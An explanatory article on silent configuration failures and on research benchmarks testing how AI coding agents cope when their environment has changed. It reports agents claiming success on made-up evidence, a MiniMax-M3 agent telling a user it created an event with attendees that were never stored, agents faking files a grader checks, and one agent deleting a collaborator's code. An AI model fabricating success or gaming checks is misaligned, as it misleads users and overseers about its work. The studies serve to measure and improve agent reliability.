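In Debian 12, dash, the program that runs many of Debian's system scripts, interprets the pattern `[^0-9]` differently. The pattern matched any character except a digit in older versions, but it now matches the digits and the character `^`. After the upgrade, a script that uses this pattern to reject port numbers containing anything other than digits will reject `8080` and accept `http`. Dash reports no error because the pattern is valid under both readings. If the script prints "invalid port number", the user will probably look for the mistake in the number.

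Similarly, MySQL once let a user name a file for the database's log while another setting sent the log to a table inside the database. It accepted both settings and wrote nothing to the file. Yin and colleagues show that the developers added a warning, which said that log tables were in use despite the file name and named the option that would change this.

A wrong setting can also go unnoticed until the program first needs it. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, call these latent errors. In one of their cases, an administrator of Squid, a server that passes on web traffic, had entered a path to a program that did not exist. Squid used this path only when it started a new log file, so it ran normally for days before hanging for more than seven hours. Finding the cause took 48 hours, 26 rounds of questions and answers, and two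 incorrect patches. Li (2017) describes the same weakness in Yum, a package installer that works with a non-existent cache folder until it needs something from the cache.

At the storage company that Xu and colleagues studied, latent errors made up 47.6% of configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones. They took about 31% longer to diagnose on average than errors that appeared at startup. They tend to be severe largely because many of the settings that stay unused control backups or the switch to a spare machine, so the error appears when something else has already failed.

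Silent failures are hard for both people and agents because nothing prompts them to look, and because the symptom may appear far from the cause. After a silent failure, the model's next input contains ordinary output instead of the error that a loud failure would produce, often with exit status 0, which normally means success. To notice the failure, the agent would have to check a result that looks fine.

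People are also more likely than agents to be there when the consequences of a mistake appear. An administrator may hear complaints or notice that the machine is slow, and remember what she changed last week. An agent that entered the wrong path for Squid would have finished its run days before the server hung, and a new session would have no record of the change unless somebody had saved one.

An error message does not guarantee a good response, though. Xu and colleagues describe a failure in MapReduce, a system that divides large computing jobs among many machines. The program could not use a working folder because the folder had the wrong owner. It caught the error, logged that it was retrying, and retried endlessly. The ownership setting was stored on disk, so retrying could not fix it.

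### How engineers limit drift

Declaring the desired state in code, as Terraform users do, gives everyone a common record of that state and a way to restore it. This works if people make all their changes through the code or copy them into it soon afterwards. Otherwise, the tool can undo an emergency repair. The code must also be correct, because Terraform will restore any wrong value it contains.

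Drift detection compares the record with the real system at intervals and reports the differences. Terraform can do this only for resources in its state file. Some commercial products scan the entire cloud account instead, but Yang and colleagues point out that constant scanning is slow and may exceed the provider's request limits. Their system, NSYNC, reads the provider's audit log, which records changes however they are made. This works only if the log is switched on and someone can work out from it what the engineer was trying to do.

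This last step is difficult. Yang and colleagues created 372 changes in five real Terraform projects and had their system update the code to match. It succeeded on the first attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for an ordinary Claude agent. Every change in these tests belonged in the code. On a real system, an engineer first has to decide whether a difference is a repair worth keeping, a temporary experiment or a mistake, and she can't determine that by comparing settings.

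Too many alerts can make detection useless, because people stop reading them. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, used fixed rules to sort changes into four levels of risk. In tests on more than 150 Terraform workspaces, filtering by risk removed 73% of the alerts and kept 94% of the changes that mattered for security. People would not have seen the other 6%, so the filter makes sense only where they would otherwise miss more than 6% of these changes because there were too many alerts.

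Checks before a change catch some errors while they are still easy to fix. `terraform plan` is one, although it covers only what Terraform manages. Programs can also test their own settings when they start. Xu and colleagues found that many settings for error handling, backup and recovery in six widely used systems had no dedicated check at startup. The share without one ranged from 14.0% in MySQL to 93.2% in HDFS, a system for storing files across many machines. They built a tool, PCHECK, that imitates at startup how the program will later use each setting and checks for errors. It caught at least 75% of 58 real latent errors.

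A check helps only if it tests what the program will later need, and if nothing changes before then. After the Squid failure, the developers added a check that the program's path exists. But the path could still lead to the wrong type of file, or to one that Squid has no permission to run.

Engineers also try to make operations idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. The command `mkdir logs` creates a folder but fails the second time because the folder already exists. With `mkdir -p logs`, the second run does nothing and reports success. A script that adds a line to a configuration file each time it runs is not idempotent, because three runs leave three copies. A safe version first checks whether the line is there. Idempotence lets a person or an agent restart an interrupted job without working out how far it got.

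*A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (2025) analysed 447 open-source repositories and 94 company projects and found that idempotency defects, which make a script unsafe to run repeatedly, were infrequent but recurred across projects. Even an idempotent script can cause problems if its intended result is out of date. For example, a script that sets the database address to last month's server restores the old address each time it runs.

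Some teams replace outdated servers instead of repairing them, starting each new one from a standard image. IBM describes this practice as immutable infrastructure. Anything that existed only on the old server, including manual changes, is lost, so someone first has to check that the server doesn't hold the only copy of a customer's data or of a fix that nobody wrote down.

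## What happens when one assumption is broken on purpose

When an agent fails on a machine that has drifted, the drift may not be the cause. The task may have been too hard, or the agent may never have touched the part that changed. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues separated these explanations by giving agents the same task in two environments, an ordinary one and a copy with one difference. They studied how an agent had already solved the task and chose a difference that would affect something the solution relied on.

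AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) makes these copies. On the largest of three task sets, the average pass@1 of seven models fell from 84.1% in the original environments to 53.4% in the altered ones. Even the weaker models often noticed that something was wrong, but they were much less likely to work out the cause.

### What a solution takes for granted

Singh and colleagues define a task as T = (I, E, G), where I is the instruction the agent reads, E is the environment, usually a container, and G is the grader. The grader is a set of scripts that run fixed tests on the result afterwards, for instance by sending a request to a server that the agent had to start. No person or model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

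In AGNI, an assumption belongs to a particular successful run. Suppose a task asks for the number of errors in a set of log files. One agent counts them with the search command `grep`, and another writes a short Python program. Removing `grep` from the machine breaks the search, but the Python program still runs. The instruction mentions neither tool, so nobody could predict from it which solution would fail. AGNI therefore starts from successful runs. It keeps the instruction and the grader but replaces the environment E with E′, in which one assumption behind a successful run is false.

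The study has a name for each of the four types of assumption. The examples below follow the researchers' instructions to the model that designs the changes.

| Dimension | What the agent takes for granted | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which files and information exist, and where | A second file closely resembles the right one |
| Control | Which tools and commands it can use | A common command is missing, and its substitute is not obvious |
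| Constraints | What it is able or allowed to do | A folder refuses new files halfway through the task |
| Dynamics | How programs respond to its commands | A different time zone or software version alters the results |

### How AGNI makes an altered task

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fills every role in AGNI, from solving the tasks to designing the changes and checking the results. In one task, the agent had to start a server for MLflow, a program that keeps track of machine-learning models, and then train a small model and register it there. AGNI turns a task like this into an altered one in six steps:

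1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if all eight attempts fail, because a score of zero cannot fall any further.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the task, a reference solution and the eight attempts, and lists what the solutions relied on. In the MLflow task, the agents had started the server with `nohup`, so they relied on that command.
3. It proposes five changes for each suitable dimension. For each change, it names the assumption that would become false, how an agent that does not adapt would fail, and what a successful agent would have to do. AGNI discards near-duplicates and impractical ideas.
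4. It edits the environment and writes a new reference solution. In the MLflow task, it added the false `nohup` that refuses to launch the server.
5. AGNI runs both reference solutions in the altered environment. The old one must fail and the new one must pass. GPT-5.5 must also succeed in at least one of eight fresh attempts.
6. GPT-5.5 reads the fresh attempts step by step. Each one that passed must have dealt with the change legitimately. If any attempt tried to cheat, for example by faking a file that the grader checks, AGNI rejects the altered task.

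The fifth step ensures that the change matters to at least one solution, but it also makes some drop in scores almost certain. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 for changes that would make a weaker or less careful agent fail more often, and advised against changes that an agent could resolve with one look at a folder, such as a renamed directory. They then selected a mix of mild and severe changes for the final test. The average drop therefore depends heavily on their choices and does not estimate how often everyday changes make agents fail. Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model faced the same changes.

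The directions also forbid the instruction, readme files and comments from mentioning the change. Real changes often leave more clues. For example, Debian 12's pip error explains the restriction and suggests alternatives.

In other ways, the altered tasks are easier than real work. Each contains only one change, while a machine that nobody has updated for a year may differ from the agent's expectations in many places, and one fault can hide another. The agent can also solve every altered task alone, so it never needs a file that only the user has. An agent that stops to ask a question fails, because nobody is there to answer.

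The researchers also had GPT-5.5 rate how plausible each change was on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 345 changes in the final test, 72% received a 4 or 5, where 4 means a recognizable change of the kind that happens on real systems. These ratings come only from GPT-5.5, which also designed the changes, and they concern whether a change could happen, not how often it does.

### Scores before and after the change

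The final test has 140 tasks from Endless Terminals, a large collection of generated command-line tasks, 118 from a benchmark called TB-Lite, and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model made five attempts at each version of a task, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The adaptation gap is the difference between the two scores:

adaptation gap = pass@1 in the original environment − pass@1 in the altered environment

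On Endless Terminals, the gap is 22.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 (97.0 − 74.5) and 36.4 points for xAI's Grok-4.20 (71.9 − 35.5). The table gives the gap for all seven models, with the two scores in brackets. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
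| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
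| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

Every model did worse on every task set. The absolute drop in success rate can understate the effect on models that rarely succeeded to begin with. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B's absolute drop was half of GPT-5.4-mini's, but it lost more than half of its original success rate, while GPT-5.4-mini lost less than 40%. As a share of the original score, the average drop was largest on TB-Lite, at about 41%, compared with about 37% on Endless Terminals and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.

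Some models' rankings changed when the environments were altered. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the original environments but more than 12 points behind both in the altered ones. Its lead over them on Terminal-Bench 2 also reversed, while on TB-Lite it trailed both even in the original environments. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 swapped places only on Endless Terminals, so that reversal may be due to the particular tasks. Singh and colleagues conclude that a model's score in a familiar environment can overstate how well it adapts, and the results for GPT-5.4-mini support this well. It ran at high reasoning effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with reasoning switched off. However, more reasoning effort narrowed the gap between original and altered environments for some models, and training on altered tasks narrowed it for others.

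AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once in both versions, which raises GPT-5.5's scores. But the changes also target GPT-5.5's habits, which should lower its scores on the altered versions more than other models' scores. AGNI therefore checked whether the other models relied on the same parts of the environment. Depending on the model and the task set, agents used the changed tool, path or file in 90.7% to 99.0% of the altered runs, and at most 2.7% of successful runs never touched it. The changes were therefore relevant to all seven models, although an agent can use a file without sharing GPT-5.5's assumptions about it.

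All the models ran in one harness, Terminus-2. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two other models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, and the same model's pass rate varied by up to 8 points between harnesses. In the dependency-upgrade tests of Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.5's success rate varied by almost 15 points. A different harness could easily reorder GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which finished within half a point of each other on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. But the harness is unlikely to account for a 49-point gap, especially since each model used the same one in both environments.

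### When the agent knows about the change

The researchers also ran a third version of each Endless Terminals task. The environment was the altered one, but the instruction ended with a note of two to six sentences that described the change and gave no advice on handling it. For the MLflow task, a note of this kind would say that `nohup` refuses to launch the server, but not that the server starts without it. Two more formulas measure the effect:

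disclosure gain = pass@1 with the note − pass@1 without it

recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

With the note, models regained an average of 71.7% of the points they had lost (the recovery fraction), and individual models ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. GPT-5.5 had lost 22.5 points, so a recovery fraction in that range means it regained 13 to 18 points and scored between about 88% and 93%. The same calculation puts Grok-4.20 between about 57% and 65% with the note, up from 35.5% without it.

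So the models could have completed many of the tasks they failed if they had known what was different. But diagnosis may not account for the whole 71.7%, because the note does more than name the cause. The agent receives it before committing to a plan, so it has nothing to abandon. The note also singles out the one fact that matters, which ordinary documentation seldom does.

*Experience Rot* (November 2026) suggests that documentation is a weaker remedy. It tested agents on a service that had changed. With complete documentation, agents with no earlier experience of the service succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. In one case, the tool's description listed a field named `guests`, but the agents still wrote `attendees`, the name they had learned before. The description gave the right name but didn't mark it as new, which may be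 why it helped less than an explicit note.

### Between noticing a change and getting past it

The scores alone do not show where an agent went wrong. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the altered runs on Endless Terminals turn by turn and mark the stages that each run reached:

- Observed: the agent's commands produced output with evidence of this particular change. A general error message does not count.
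- Recognized: the agent treated the evidence as unexpected.
- Diagnosed: the agent identified the changed condition well enough to respond to it. Restating the symptom is not enough.
- Revised: the agent used a different method that got past the obstacle. Failed attempts and cheating do not count.

An agent can skip a stage. If it tries several commands until one works, for example, it has revised its method without diagnosing anything.

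GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, but they differed widely after that.

| Share of altered runs on Endless Terminals | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the method successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |
| Retried a failed method at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |

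Grok-4.20 lost about 25 points between recognition and diagnosis and another 8 between diagnosis and revision, so its main difficulty was explaining what it had noticed. GPT-5.5 lost only 3 points across both steps. It failed 25.5% of its runs and never recognized the change in 19.4%, so missed signs could account for most of its failures.

Newer models don't necessarily notice more. In *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026), agents explored an environment that changed partway through and reported how they thought it worked. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, their reports were identical before and after the change. For GPT-6-Luna, a later OpenAI model, the figure was 65.6%. These rates are not comparable with the 80% above, because working out how an environment behaves is different from completing a command-line task.

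Agents that did not find the cause often repeated themselves. A step counts as a retry if the agent repeats a failed method or changes only superficial details. GPT-5.4-mini retried in only 15.2% of its runs, but after a retry, its next step was another retry half the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Other agents gave up early. Mistral Large 3, for example, declared itself finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of its runs.

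The models that adapted well also worked longer. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used an average of 1.4 to 2.2 more turns in the altered environments than in the original ones, while the three weakest models added less than one. This doesn't necessarily mean that persistence leads to success, because an agent that finds the cause of a problem has more left to do than one that stops.

In every model, runs in which the agent diagnosed the change before revising passed more often than runs in which it revised without a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 passed 96% of runs with a diagnosis and 68% without one, while Grok-4.20 passed 64% and 20%. Part of the difference may come from easier tasks, where agents are more likely both to find the cause and to pass. Grok-4.20's 64% is not far below the 71.9% it scored in the original environments, so its remaining failures after a diagnosis may have been mostly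 the kind it would have had anyway.

These stage figures are less certain than the pass rates because GPT-5.5 judged the runs, including its own. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for conversational assistants, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. On one of its measures, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but by only 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. The AGNI judge had stricter instructions, which required it to support every label with the agent's visible reasoning, its commands or their output. But that rule could put Grok-4.20 at a disadvantage. It ran without extended reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, so Grok-4.20 may have written down less of what it had worked out.

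The judge cannot have produced the whole difference between the two models, because their scores in the altered environments differ by 39 points on the fixed tests, which involve no judge. The size of the drop from recognition to diagnosis is less certain, and a second judge from another company would be a useful check.

### Three pairs of runs

Singh and colleagues also describe pairs of runs in which the agent faced the same change but the outcomes differed. The pairs show what an agent does at the point where it succeeds or fails, but not how common each outcome is, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

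In two runs of the MLflow task, GPT-5.4-mini encountered the broken `nohup`. Both times, it tried to start the server and got the message "Operation not permitted". In one run, the agent read the log of the failed launch, saw that `nohup` was the problem and started the server in the background without it. It then checked that the server responded to a request, trained the model and registered it. All three tests passed. In the other run, the agent kept trying launch commands that used `nohup`. It never got the server working, and all three tests failed.

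Both agents used the same model, instruction and tools. Language models generate text partly at random, so two attempts can diverge early and end very differently. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a given change, which is why the researchers ran each task five times.

In another task, the agent had to count the lines containing `ERROR`, `WARNING` and `INFO` in a folder of log files. The altered environment kept the same text but changed its encoding, the rule for turning letters into bytes, from the usual UTF-8 to UTF-16LE. UTF-16LE adds a zero byte after each letter of these words, so a plain `grep` search for `ERROR` reports zero matches, just as it would for logs without any errors.

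Both agents first got counts of zero and found them suspicious. The one running GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, found the marker that identifies UTF-16, decoded the files with Python and counted again. It reported 4, 3 and 8 lines, and passed all three tests. The other, running GPT-5.5, repeated its `grep` searches, got more zeros and concluded that the words were not in the logs, so a user would have read that the system had logged no errors. The extra searches could not settle the question because they had the same flaw as the first. In the terms of the stage analysis, the agent recognized the problem but did not diagnose it.

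The third pair involves the overridden database setting. The task was to build a login service in Java and package it as a single file that others can run. The environment variable `SPRING_DATASOURCE_URL` pointed the service to a missing file. GPT-5.5 built the package without an error in both runs. In one, it launched the service and got a message about the missing file. It looked through the environment variables, found the override, set the database connection explicitly in the application and rebuilt it. It then checked that the service started and that a user could log in. All ten tests passed. In the other run, it confirmed that the package was in the right folder and declared the task complete. The service could not start, and all ten tests ended in errors.

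The agent in the failed run stopped before it had seen any evidence of the change, so it had nothing to diagnose. It only had to start the program it had built, a sensible check on any machine. The successful repair might not suit every machine, though. On a company's server, the operators may use that variable to choose the database and would not want an application that ignores it.

Unlike the login service, which gives an error when someone starts it, the service in *Experience Rot* accepted outdated requests without returning an error. When its documentation was incomplete, agents with no experience of it succeeded in 63% of tasks, because their default guess sometimes matched the current version. Agents whose experience was still valid always succeeded. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23% of tasks, and all of them began by using the old meaning. They also reported their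 failures as successes. One agent running MiniMax-M3 told the user it had created an event with Paul and Maya as attendees, but the service had stored the event with no attendees.

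## Why a false belief survives contrary evidence

Many agents in Singh and colleagues' tests noticed that something had changed but still failed. Finding out how a mistaken belief lasts through a run requires reading the whole trajectory and marking where it went wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues did this in *Failure as a Process* (July 2026) with 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of the runs, 1,184 had failed. The seven models tested are from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Devstral 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Kimi K2 Instruct. Each model ran in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently checked each failed run and settled the final labels.

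### Three moments in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues marked three steps in the failed runs:

- The decisive error is the mistake that determined the outcome. It need not be the first mistake in the run. The median was step 7.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median was step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first output showing that something had gone wrong. The median was step 16.

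The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way in. The median step for the decisive error and the median step for lock-in are five steps apart, but most agents had less time than that to correct the error. The median gap within a run was one step, and in 39.1% of failed runs the decisive error and lock-in fell on the same step. However, 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

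The annotators placed these marks in hindsight, so lock-in means only that the agent did not recover afterward. Another attempt from the same point might have succeeded. The study also leaves out runs that timed out or crashed, so it probably underrepresents runs in which the agent struggled for a long time.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether an outside model could detect lock-in as it happened. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs and asked whether each run could no longer recover. It was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it caught only 28.8% of the runs that had locked in, even when given the task's requirements. Claude had not committed to a plan in these runs, so its low detection rate suggests that the evidence in a trajectory is often hard to see.

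### A folder change that did not happen

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a project folder with its history stored in a `.git` subfolder. The agent started in the folder `/app`. At step 2, it ran a command that searched for `.git` and used `cd` to move to the folder containing it. The command printed nothing, which is normal when `cd` works, so the agent assumed it had moved, but it was still in `/app`.

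The search had probably found no repository. In that case, `dirname`, the next part of the command, returns a single dot, which stands for the current folder. The command would then have left the agent in the folder it was already in, without producing an error.

At step 6, the agent tried to create a branch in the repository and again got no output. Zhao and colleagues identify this step as the point of lock-in. This time the lack of output indicated a problem, because Git normally prints a message when it creates a branch and an error when someone runs it outside a repository. The agent wrote every page of the site in `/app` from step 7 to step 22 without an error. At step 23 it tried to save its work with `git add -A` and got the message "fatal: not a git repository". If it had run `pwd`, which prints the current folder, at step 3, it could have found the mistake 20 steps earlier.

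Older agents also lost track of which folder they were in. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, tested agents in a simulated Linux file system and found that this mistake caused 23% of GPT-4.1's failures and 10% of o3's. These percentages come from small samples (GPT-4.1's 23% is three tasks out of 13).

### A missing program mistaken for a refusal

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause. In the largest group, 30.7%, the agent acted on a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. Gaps in knowledge caused 24.0%, and neglect of a stated requirement caused 14.9%. Obstacles outside the agent's control caused only 8.8%.

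The false-premise category includes both misunderstandings of what the user wants and false beliefs about the environment, such as where a file is, so the 30.7% does not show how often false beliefs about the environment cause a run to fail. Some errors in other categories, such as misread output (4.4%), can also give an agent false beliefs about the machine.

Zhao and colleagues' example does concern the environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a folder at `/srv/shared` with particular access rules. It began with `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, and the shell returned `sudo: not found`. This error means that `sudo` is not installed or not in `PATH`, but the agent concluded that it did not have administrator rights.

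The agent then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, and the shell printed `sudo: not found` again. The shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeds, so `mkdir` must have worked and `/srv/shared` now existed. But the agent wrote, "I lack permissions to create /srv/shared." It tried the same pair of commands with a folder under `/tmp`, got the same message, and decided that it could not create folders there either.

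In the end, the agent built the folder in its own home directory, which was the wrong place, then set the access rules and checked them. The check showed that the rules were correct and that the home directory was `/root`, which belongs to the administrator account. The agent had apparently been the administrator from the start and did not need `sudo`.

GPT-5 saw little evidence against its belief until step 23. Gemini had contrary evidence by step 2, but it took each error message as further proof that it lacked permission. Running `id`, which shows the current account, or checking whether `/srv/shared` existed would have settled the question.

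### What agents do with error signals

Mistakes are common in successful runs too. In 71% of them, the agent recovered from at least one error, and a typical recovery took five steps. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

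This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In a failed run, the agent had to respond before lock-in, which typically came around step 12, while in a successful run it had until the end. Also, an agent that made an error and still succeeded will almost always have responded to that error. The figures are consistent with the view that responding to signals leads to success, but they do not prove it.

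Ignoring contrary evidence originally caused only 4.1% of decisive errors. It seems to affect how long a failure lasts more than how it starts. The table shows what agents mostly did after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
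| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success on made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected that something was wrong, and they used more steps than any other group. Each repair could be sensible on its own without fixing the real cause.

Fabricated success, in which an agent supports a claim of success with fake evidence, was the main behaviour in 15% of failed runs and appeared in 26%. In 84% of cases, it began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a result of failure rather than its cause. The timing fits, but it may partly follow from the definition of lock-in. An agent that invents a result usually stops looking for the real one, so an annotator could reasonably mark that step as the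 point of no return.

### Answers left in plain sight

Agents also pass over useful information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a script named `solution.sh` in the working folder. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as managing email through simulated apps, it was an extra command described as "returns the complete solution to this task".

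A solution counted as seen if the agent's output included it, and as used if the agent ran any command that referred to it. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on terminal tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
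|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The script could help the agents. GPT-OSS-120B solved 44.5% of the ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks and 55.9% when the folder contained the solution.

An agent might have good reasons to leave such a file alone. Using it could be cheating, which developers try to train models not to do, and the file could be a trap. If agents avoided it out of honesty or caution, the low rates would reflect well on them.

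To find out why agents left the solution unused, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what each agent wrote in the three turns after seeing it. GLM-4.7 found no run in which an agent avoided the solution out of suspicion. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of the runs where they left the solution unused. On SWE-bench Verified, they did not mention the solution in more than 96% of those runs. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B did not mention it in 50.0% of those runs and mentioned it without acting on it in another 44.6%.

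The judge's findings do not settle the question, because an agent can decline to cheat without writing down why. Two details of the Terminal-Bench tests are more convincing evidence that inattention explains most cases better than caution does, though caution may explain a few. The standard prompt told agents to investigate every file they found, which included the script. And when the researchers put the solution in a file named `README.md`, which no agent would avoid out of honesty, GPT-OSS-120B used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly the rate for `solution.sh`.

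The experiment shows that agents overlook relevant output they were not looking for, which could also help a false belief survive. It does not test whether agents give up a belief when the output contradicts it, because an agent can ignore the solution and complete the task its own way without believing anything false.

Engländer and colleagues say that agents lack "environmental curiosity". Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to using the word "curiosity" for current agents. They argue that a curious system has to keep a model of its environment, improve it through interaction and choose actions for the information they will provide. A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, and new observations only add to its context. Fixed weights may partly explain why false beliefs survive, but they cannot be the full explanation, because agents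 with fixed weights do sometimes revise their beliefs, as GPT-5.4-mini did about the log files that seemed to contain no errors. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether processing within the context could amount to real learning.

### When the workspace changes during the task

The strongest evidence on newer models comes from tests in which a true belief becomes false partway through the task. Rapoport tested this with four changes to configuration files. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 120 scenarios and, in October 2026, reported results for 17 systems, each a model in a particular harness.

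The agent works on a programming task as usual. At a chosen step, the researchers save the conversation, the files and the state of the tools, then continue from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once with a change to something relevant to the task. Each scenario has nine possible points for the change, which makes 1,080 pairs of runs per system.

For each pair, C is 1 if the agent succeeds in the unchanged copy and 0 if it fails. S is the same for the changed copy. P is 1 if the agent had already completed the task before the change was due. The score is:

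pair score = max(C × S, P)

The agent normally gets credit only if it succeeds in both copies. The paired success rate averages these scores, weighting each of the 12 types of change equally. The last column below shows how much of a system's success in the unchanged copies carried over to the changed ones.

| System | Unchanged copy | Changed copy | Paired success | Success that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
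| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 20.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 11.3% | 23.9% |

All 17 systems did worse after a change. More capable systems did not keep a larger share of their successes. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 20.5% of unchanged copies but kept 34.6% of that success after a change. The results depended heavily on what had changed.

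| What changed | Paired success |
|---|---|
| A user added code where the agent was working | Kimi K3 63.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 60.8% |
| A collaborator changed code that the agent's part depended on indirectly | GPT-6 Astra 57.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.3% |
| An outside operation had a different result from the one its response suggested | GPT-6 Astra 22.1%, GLM-5.3-Flash 18.5%; 13 systems scored zero |
| A requirement that had been hidden became visible | Claude Fable 5.1 16.2%, GPT-6 Astra 14.9%; 13 systems scored zero |
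| A running process, port, lock or cache changed | MiMo V2.5-Pro 0.6%; 16 systems scored zero |
| A tool's interface, authorization or session changed | All 17 systems scored zero |
| A result the agent relied on went out of date | All 17 systems scored zero |

The agents did best when the change was in the code, which they were reading anyway, and worst when it affected the tools and processes around the code or the evidence they used to judge their work.

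### How far strict scoring explains the zeros

Seventeen zeros in a row could mean that the test is unreasonable. Huang and colleagues confirmed that each scenario could be solved using only the tools available to the agent, but the scoring is strict. An agent has to complete the task, preserve other people's work, keep its edits within the allowed files and avoid forbidden side effects. In the changed copy, it must also look at the current state after the change and before its first edit. If it fails any check that applies, the whole attempt fails.

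Huang and colleagues published detailed records of 24 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol, including two with tool or session changes and two with stale evidence. In all four, the agent also failed the unchanged copy, so the pair score would have been zero even if it had handled the change perfectly. Four cases from one system cannot explain why the other 16 systems scored zero, but they show that a zero is not proof that the change caused the failure.

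In three of those four cases, the agent's code also failed the task's own checks after the change, so the extra rules did not cause these failures. In one, the agent had to switch off a duplicate-code check in Pylint, a tool that looks for problems in Python code. The tool session changed while the agent was working. The agent made its edit, ran the test command it had, and reported 18 passing tests, but the code failed both the original and the updated checks.

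Strict scoring mattered more in the fourth case. The agent had to add an item to a version report in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the researchers had switched the agent's source of evidence to an old result. The agent switched the source back and made a correct edit, but it never fetched the new result and also edited outside the allowed scope. The code passed the task's checks, and many engineers would have accepted it after removing the extra edits.

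GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in the unchanged copies of 11 of the 24 scenarios and the changed copies of four. Its code still passed the task's checks in nine of the 20 changed copies it failed. Some of these nine failures were serious. In Django, a collaborator had added a shared function that controlled when two operations could cancel out. The agent first used the function, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed because none covered the collaborator's work. In another case, the agent lost credit for adding a test to a file it was not supposed to edit.

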